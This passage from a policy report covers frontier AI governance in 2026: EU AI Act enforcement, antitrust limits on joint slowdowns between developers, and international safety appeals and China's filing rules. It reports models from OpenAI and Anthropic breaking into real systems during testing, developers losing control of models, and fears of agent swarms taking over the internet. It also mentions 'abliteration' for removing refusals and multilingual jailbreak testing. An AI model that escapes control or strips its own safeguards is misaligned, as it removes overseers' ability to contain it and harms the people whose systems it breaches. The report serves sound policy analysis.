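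Google signed but warned that the act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove in another way that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. In a statement quoted by Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. The complaint about scope has some basis, since the act does not mention 20-day evaluations or five-day deadlines. But the act's duties are so general that somebody has to supply the details.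 Without a code, Meta would have had to guess what the AI Office wanted, which is roughly its position now that it has refused to sign.

Signing the code gives a company some advantages but not immunity. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to concentrate on whether signatories followed the code, which would make enforcement more predictable and reduce paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

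The code has probably become the standard even for providers that haven't signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, writes that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, a company that refuses to sign would still have to prove largely the same things, though it could choose how to present its evidence. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

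### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission got its enforcement powers on schedule on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the act's rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

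The powers come from four articles of the act, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report, sets out:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to correct a problem |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

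For a company with 50 billion euros in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be 1.5 billion euros. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, which could cost a large developer more than a fine. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

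A company under investigation by the European Commission has more procedural protection than Anthropic had during the American shutdown in June. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, lets a company see the case file and reply in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. The act also covers the choice of independent experts and how a provider must give access to its model. These protections make cases longer, and a developer may have replaced the model by the end of the case.

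Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The drafters of the safety chapter had asked for a whistleblower channel a year earlier because they thought the existing legal protections had gaps.

The first real dispute concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's case from a company blog post. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external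 evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Five days earlier, the act's scientific panel had held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall of any general-purpose model.

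The companies have a serious legal defence, because the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this exemption as the central question in the case. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

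The code gives the Commission only limited help here. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and it covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and calls for sealed environments to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. But a fine has to be based on the act, and a voluntary code can't extend the act to activities that the act excludes. The defence would be weaker for any model that was already on sale in Europe when it was tested. Timing is also an issue because the break-ins happened before 2 August, while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them.

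The AI Office has few people for a case like this. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and the unit that evaluates models had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafters of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone, and for higher pay and faster hiring like those that had helped AISI recruit from the leading developers. A team of 36 can read reports and question companies, but it would struggle to repeat the evaluations of every frontier model.

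The Commission can penalise a company without winning the argument over research, because the act also allows fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model. These cases would be much easier to prove than a failure to assess risk, and the Commission already has replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

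## Agreements between rival developers, and competition law

When a developer withholds a model under the European code or its own safety framework, its competitors can go on selling theirs. Some protocols would therefore work only if several companies adopted them at the same time. But competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American developers called for slower progress, and within a week four of the companies were defendants in an antitrust suit.

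### Why a company may not want to delay alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, have new models ready, and both models would be safer after three more months of work. The market is worth 12. If the companies release at the same time, each gets 6, but if one releases first, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each rushed release also costs each company 3 in expected harm, because an accident would bring lawsuits and stricter rules for the whole industry.

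| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A is 1 better off releasing now, since it gains 4 in sales and loses 3 in expected harm. B faces the same choice. So both release and each ends up with 0, although each would have had 6 if both had waited.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors tend to punish a company that falls behind.

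A government can change the outcome by fining any company that releases early. With a fine of 2, A gets 5 instead of 7 if it releases while B waits, and −2 instead of 0 if both release, so delaying is better for A whatever B does. The fine has to be larger if officials miss some violations. If they catch only half, a fine above 2 is enough to make delaying the better choice, but it must exceed 4 to have the same effect as a certain fine of more than 2.

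Verification helps less without a fine. If A learns within days that B has broken their agreement, A can release too, and B ends up with about 0 instead of 7. Each company then has a reason to keep the agreement if it expects the other to keep it. But a company that expects its rival to cheat will still release first.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company that expected to lose more than 4 from its own rushed release would wait even if its rival did not. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also reward caution. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, a good reputation worth more than 1 would make it profitable to delay alone. This incentive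 probably works better for practices that cost little, such as publishing a risk report, than for giving up months of sales.

### What companies already share

Rival developers work together on safety mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which four of them founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum runs workshops for its members' safety staff and publishes technical reports on subjects such as biological risk and safety frameworks. It also helped start a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

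In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to attack or misuse models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if one company finds a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models, it can warn them before publishing anything.

A company usually loses little by sharing a jailbreak, and it benefits when others do the same, so it is much less tempted to cheat than it would be in a joint delay. Sharing also carries little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Information about capabilities is more sensitive, because it can reveal how close a competitor is to its next release.

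The forum's agreement does not limit how fast its members train or release models. The leaders of several developers proposed such limits in September 2026.

### The September calls to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Amodei's own reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

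Amodei wrote that calls in 2023 for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought current models were far better to study, so an extra year or two would be worth having. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training and research continued.

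He proposed three steps, with governments doing more at each one. First, companies would let in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done with METR, and he wanted governments to require the other companies to do the same. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. The embedded evaluators could also check whether a company was keeping to these limits. The third step was agreement with authoritarian governments.

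Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but did not think OpenAI needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. He also said safety concerns would delay the company's stock market listing. Musk supported a slowdown, and Martin reported that Google's leaders also agreed with Amodei within a day. As reported, none of these responses included a date, a limit on computing power or any other figure that would show whether a company had slowed down.

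The companies had been talking before the essay appeared. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites people familiar with discussions about creating an organisation to set industry standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### The administration's response

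Trump opposed the calls for a slowdown, and ABC News reported that the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described his comment as the first public sign of the administration's view.

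The administration's position later hardened. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. By "moat-digging," the administration meant that the companies were trying to protect their businesses from new competitors. Amodei's essay had asked for a narrower waiver, covering certain conversations about safety.

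Some senators had been more receptive. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill while it was being negotiated. Congress had not enacted an exemption by mid-September.

The White House accord committed its six signatories to regular meetings on safety standards. Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. If the companies used one to agree on release dates, they would face the same legal risk as they would anywhere else.

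### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to postpone pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) covered the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

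The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its forecasting model understates the effect slightly. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and much of what it learns can still go into the next AI model.

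The group expected more from waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day period, and Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

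These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. They also assume that developers keep the waiting period in place for as long as progress is rapid, and that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous.

According to the payoff table, a company in Anthropic's position would not delay at all. One explanation is that Anthropic was ahead, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and a leader can give up a few weeks more safely than anyone else. Anthropic may also have lost less than six weeks of progress, as the forecast suggests. And it was asking Congress to impose similar limits on everyone, which is easier for a company that has already accepted one itself. Karpf also noted, in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's concern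 had not led him to delay Anthropic's own stock market listing.

### When an agreement restrains trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic's six-week delay did not raise this problem, because a company that slows down by its own decision has made no agreement with a competitor. The delay would have been legally dangerous if Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged it together.

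Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to use the same test for biological risk would probably be lawful, because each company could still decide what to build and when to sell it. A common safety standard is usually lawful too, if outsiders can take part and nobody uses it to shut out a competitor. An agreement not to release a stronger model before June is much harder to defend, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

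The companies could not easily defend such an agreement by proving that it made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers could try to argue that a short delay improves the product, but arguing that competition makes them move too fast would be close to the argument the Court rejected.

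The law is strict because a price cartel has the same payoffs as a joint delay. If "keeps prices high" replaces "delays" in the table, both companies still do better when both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Customers gain when a cartel breaks down, so antitrust law is designed to make such agreements fail. When the product is dangerous, however, the public may gain if the agreement holds.

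Agreements to slow technology can also hurt the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to conspire in this way. A court reviewing an agreement between AI developers would have to distinguish a delay that reduces danger from one that saves the companies money.

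### What a waiver, a letter or guidance would do

People in this debate use "waiver" loosely. In general, only Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law, and the agencies can only say how they intend to enforce it.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Protection from the government | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Congress | Full, for the conduct it covers | Full, if the statute says so |
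| Business review letter | Justice Department | States whether the department currently intends to sue over a specific plan, and can be withdrawn | None |
| Advisory opinion | FTC | Similar, for a plan submitted to the commission | None |
| General guidelines | Both agencies | Explain how the agencies judge agreements of a given kind | None, though judges may find them persuasive |

A business review letter would suit a standards body. The companies would describe who could join, what information they would exchange and how they would avoid discussing prices and launch plans. The Justice Department would then say whether it objected. Such letters often take months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the department promised answers within a week to companies cooperating on medical supplies.

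According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were already revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They had issued the last version in 2000 and withdrawn it in December 2024 without replacing it.

The Defense Production Act, an existing law, comes closer to a waiver. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence is at stake, and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the pandemic. If the administration were willing, the Act might also cover an agreement between developers to delay the wide release of a model like Mythos while software is repaired.

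In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that the debate has made the law look more restrictive than it is, and that existing avenues already leave room for joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. His argument is persuasive for testing and for sharing information about threats, but agreements on timing are more difficult.

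### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, an order stopping the alleged conduct and triple damages, which the Sherman Act allows (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

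The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal, Altman's response as the acceptance and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. They had no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

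The subscribers' claim is weakest on whether the companies agreed to anything. Altman accepted embedded evaluators and said safety work could begin, neither of which is a promise to release models more slowly. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, such as having paid for a worse model than they would otherwise have had. Their most useful evidence is Lehane's account of several weeks of joint work. If a judge lets the case proceed, their lawyers can ask for records of what the companies discussed in those weeks.

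Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. The plaintiffs quoted one company's request for legal permission as evidence against that company. Lawyers at its competitors may therefore advise their executives not to request permission or attend the meeting.

### Protection for safety work, or for a cartel

The best argument for an exemption is that agency guidance cannot stop suits like this one. If a joint delay would prevent serious harm, companies need protection from private plaintiffs as well as from the government, and the *Professional Engineers* ruling makes it risky to rely on the courts. Congress could limit the exemption to named safety risks, require an official at every meeting, forbid any discussion of prices and have the exemption expire after two years.

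Opponents think the companies want protection from competition. A joint slowdown would let the leading developers spend less on training without losing customers, and would tend to preserve their ranking at the time it began. Standards written by the largest developers could also become expensive for start-ups to meet. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises Trump for saying no regulation was needed but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

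Companies have abused safety standards before. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982, people connected to a leading maker of boiler safety devices used their positions on a standards committee to produce a letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The leading maker's salesmen then showed the letter to customers. The Court held the engineering society liable for the damage, although the society had gained nothing itself.

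Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The Chamber asked them whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The most common answer was that companies didn't need an exemption but guidance would help, preferably through prompt review letters or advisory opinions. Several didn't trust Congress to write a sensible exemption, and one wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

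The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, did not name them alongside their answers and gave no count, so the answers are informed opinions rather than poll results. In the sharpest answer, about the *Professional Engineers* case, the respondent objected to letting agencies or courts accept less competition in exchange for safety, because they have no expertise in making that trade and advocates of other social goals would soon ask for the same treatment. That is a good reason to keep the decision away from antitrust officials, but it means a company that wants to agree on a delay with its rivals has no one to ask for approval.

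Another respondent suggested regulating developers in advance instead. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with each other, so they would need no exemption. A regulator could also fine a company that broke the rule, which would be hard to do under a private agreement. The largest developers could still lobby together to shape the law in their own favour. American antitrust law generally allows this, even when the rules they want would hurt their rivals.

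## Arrangements between several governments, and China's own

A waiting period enacted by Congress would not bind DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and American developers would quickly point this out. Governments have tried to address this problem through a network of testing institutes, a series of summits and, in the autumn of 2026, three international appeals in three months. China did not join the first two appeals. It has its own system, which requires a company to satisfy officials before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

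### What one government cannot settle alone

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so every other government depends on a foreign company's consent, and sometimes on that company's government. Britain experienced the latter when the White House asked to test new models first.

Testing also becomes wasteful if every country does it separately. If ten governments each wanted 30 days with a model and took turns, its release would be delayed by 300 days. If they tested at once, the developer would have to support ten teams. Each team might have a version with fewer safeguards, and any team could leak it. Participants at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit called the safety of frontier AI a "shared responsibility", according to a UK government statement, but the statement did not say how governments would divide the work.

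Reporting rules also differ, since the European code's duty covers a theft of model weights that harms nobody and California's does not. If the thief then attacks hospitals in a third country, that country may have no rule that applies to the developer.

### The network of testing institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety", which the British and American institutes had also removed from their names earlier that year.

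The network has no power over developers. Its members compare methods and have run joint exercises to check whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model. In the first exercise, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, they found that small differences in method could change the scores.

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards hold up in different languages. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both another AI model and people who spoke the language graded the answers.

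The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute relying on automatic grading could therefore wrongly judge a model safe because of a grading error. Translation also caused problems. A request for someone's US social security number can be translated word for word into Telugu, but it tests very little if the people who use the model in Telugu have no such number. The institutes recommended adapting prompts to local circumstances and giving human graders clearer instructions.

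The exercise used too few prompts to reliably show small differences between languages. If the institutes spread the prompts evenly, each language had about 120 for each type of harm. A measured success rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of roughly seven points, so a five-point gap between Malay and French could easily be chance.

A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The institutes said they were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores. Their list of participants includes all ten founding members except the United States.

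The first two exercises used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they were easy to arrange and developers had to agree to very little. But the network has not shown that ten governments could share access to an unreleased closed model. Sharing that access would require the developer's trust and, after September 2026, probably the US government's approval.

### What developers promised in New Delhi

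India hosted the next international AI summit in February 2026. At the Seoul summit two years earlier, companies had promised to adopt safety frameworks and to halt if they couldn't control the risks. In New Delhi, leading international developers and Indian start-ups such as Sarvam made two voluntary commitments. They would publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their models, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills. They would also improve how they test models in more languages and local settings.

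Both promises are useful, and the second addresses the problem the network had just studied. But neither covers testing for dangerous capabilities, government access before release, or when a company should stop. India wanted the summit to focus on AI's practical benefits, particularly for poorer countries, and the commitments it obtained reflect that aim.

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States nevertheless endorsed the closing declaration, as did China and more than 80 others. The declaration was non-binding, so the administration could endorse it without giving any international body authority over American companies.

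### The September call for control

By September, AI agents had broken into real systems, and several leaders wanted more than shared language. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), initiated by Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, appeared on 21 September with the backing of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, 21 countries backed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

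The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

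The third request is the most ambitious. Such an institution would need a developer or government to tell it when a model had crossed a threshold. The leaders did not propose thresholds or say who would measure models against them.

The first request is addressed to companies, but a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, and the leaders did not promise to legislate. No developer signed the statement, and the initial signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, the home countries of OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Mistral.

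Some campaigners wanted a more specific demand. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The leaders' text does not mention recursive self-improvement.

Two days after the statement came out, the heads of several AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate their technology, though the request doesn't commit the companies to anything until regulations are written. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

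### The Paris Call

Developers as well as governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November to agree the text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, which were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia).

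The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list but omits Sakana AI, without explanation. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The wording also varies slightly. Unlike the Canadian version, the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results.

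The developers' firmest promise is to have mechanisms that can stop any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The reference to internal use matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, before release. The text does not specify who decides to use the mechanisms or how quickly they must work. The promise cannot cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

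Developers also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their commitment to outside testing is much more heavily qualified. They will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could argue that this is its existing practice.

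Signatories who develop models promise to work on clear internal governance with independent oversight. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing an open model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses rely on open models, probably would not have gone further than that.

Governments and developers also jointly promise to build a common framework for evaluating models, publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, set up a public repository, and comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The last commitment could require a lot in the European Union and very little in a country that has no such standards.

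The signatories of the Paris Call commit to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems. They are more tentative about the details, seeing value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If such a mechanism had existed in June, Australia might have heard about the breach of its Medicare portal well before September. But the mechanism would have needed a deadline to guarantee this, and the Paris Call doesn't set one.

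*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the text is too weak, and noted that it has no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Without Google and Meta, the call covers only some of the developers whose incidents prompted it. I think the criticism is fair, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did accept in writing that shutdown and oversight should begin before release. The EU's own law is disputed on this point.

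Macron later suggested enforcing the principles by requiring companies to agree to them before they could access markets. A government would have to pass a law to do this, and Meta's refusal to sign the European code suggests that some companies would challenge it.

### The UN's one-year target

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted an arrangement that every country could join. The UN had already opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, attended by governments and technology companies, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported. At the dialogue, a UN scientific panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were failing to keep up with the models. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI until then.

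On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres called on countries to start talks on a framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He asked for the framework within a year and wanted countries to learn from each other's near misses as well as serious incidents (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that companies must be accountable too, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

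A year is fast for the UN, but AI is developing faster. If the hacking tasks that models can complete double in length every four months, those tasks will be eight times as long by the time the framework is due. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

More than 250 delegates, including representatives of technology companies, came to Bridgetown, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The summit's call to action mainly asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but the published accounts record no new safety commitment from a developer. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had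 heeded the September statement.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, had a more practical idea. When asked whether her government should be able to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, she said this "has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados can't inspect a model in San Francisco, but as a customer it can write that condition into a contract. One small country has little bargaining power with OpenAI, though a hundred countries using the same clause might have much more.

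### China's written commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance is nominally an industry body, but a research institute under China's industry ministry runs it, so the government was involved from the start.

The companies agreed to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and research frontier risks. Most of these commitments resemble the White House pledges of 2023. Compared with the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu had also signed, the main omissions are thresholds for intolerable risk and the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below them.

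The alliance published an updated version in July 2025, with more on frontier risks and international cooperation, and began asking signatories to disclose how they were carrying out the commitments. Some of the most informative disclosure came through peer review instead. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in the journal *Nature*, and added information about safety in response to reviewers. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework from DeepSeek.

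### Filing a model with the Chinese authorities

China's binding rules predate these pledges. Since 15 August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The measures exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China.

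A company first assesses its own model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Officials there examine the documents and test the model, and the national office must then agree. The regulator publishes a list of services that have passed, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

A technical document from February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, set out what a company's own assessment had to show:

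| What the company checks | Passing result |
|---|---|
| 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, read by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% |
| At least 300 harmless questions on sensitive subjects | Refuses no more than 5% |

No American or European rule gives developers such exact pass marks. The last row is sensible, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. But most of the test measures the wrong thing for frontier safety, and a model could easily pass while being very good at hacking into a bank's computers. The document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights.

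The document tells providers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. Officials could add such tests to the filing system without a new law, since they already examine the model before launch. The United States would first have to create the authority to examine models before launch, which EO 14409 explicitly does not do.

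### Who advises Beijing on frontier risk

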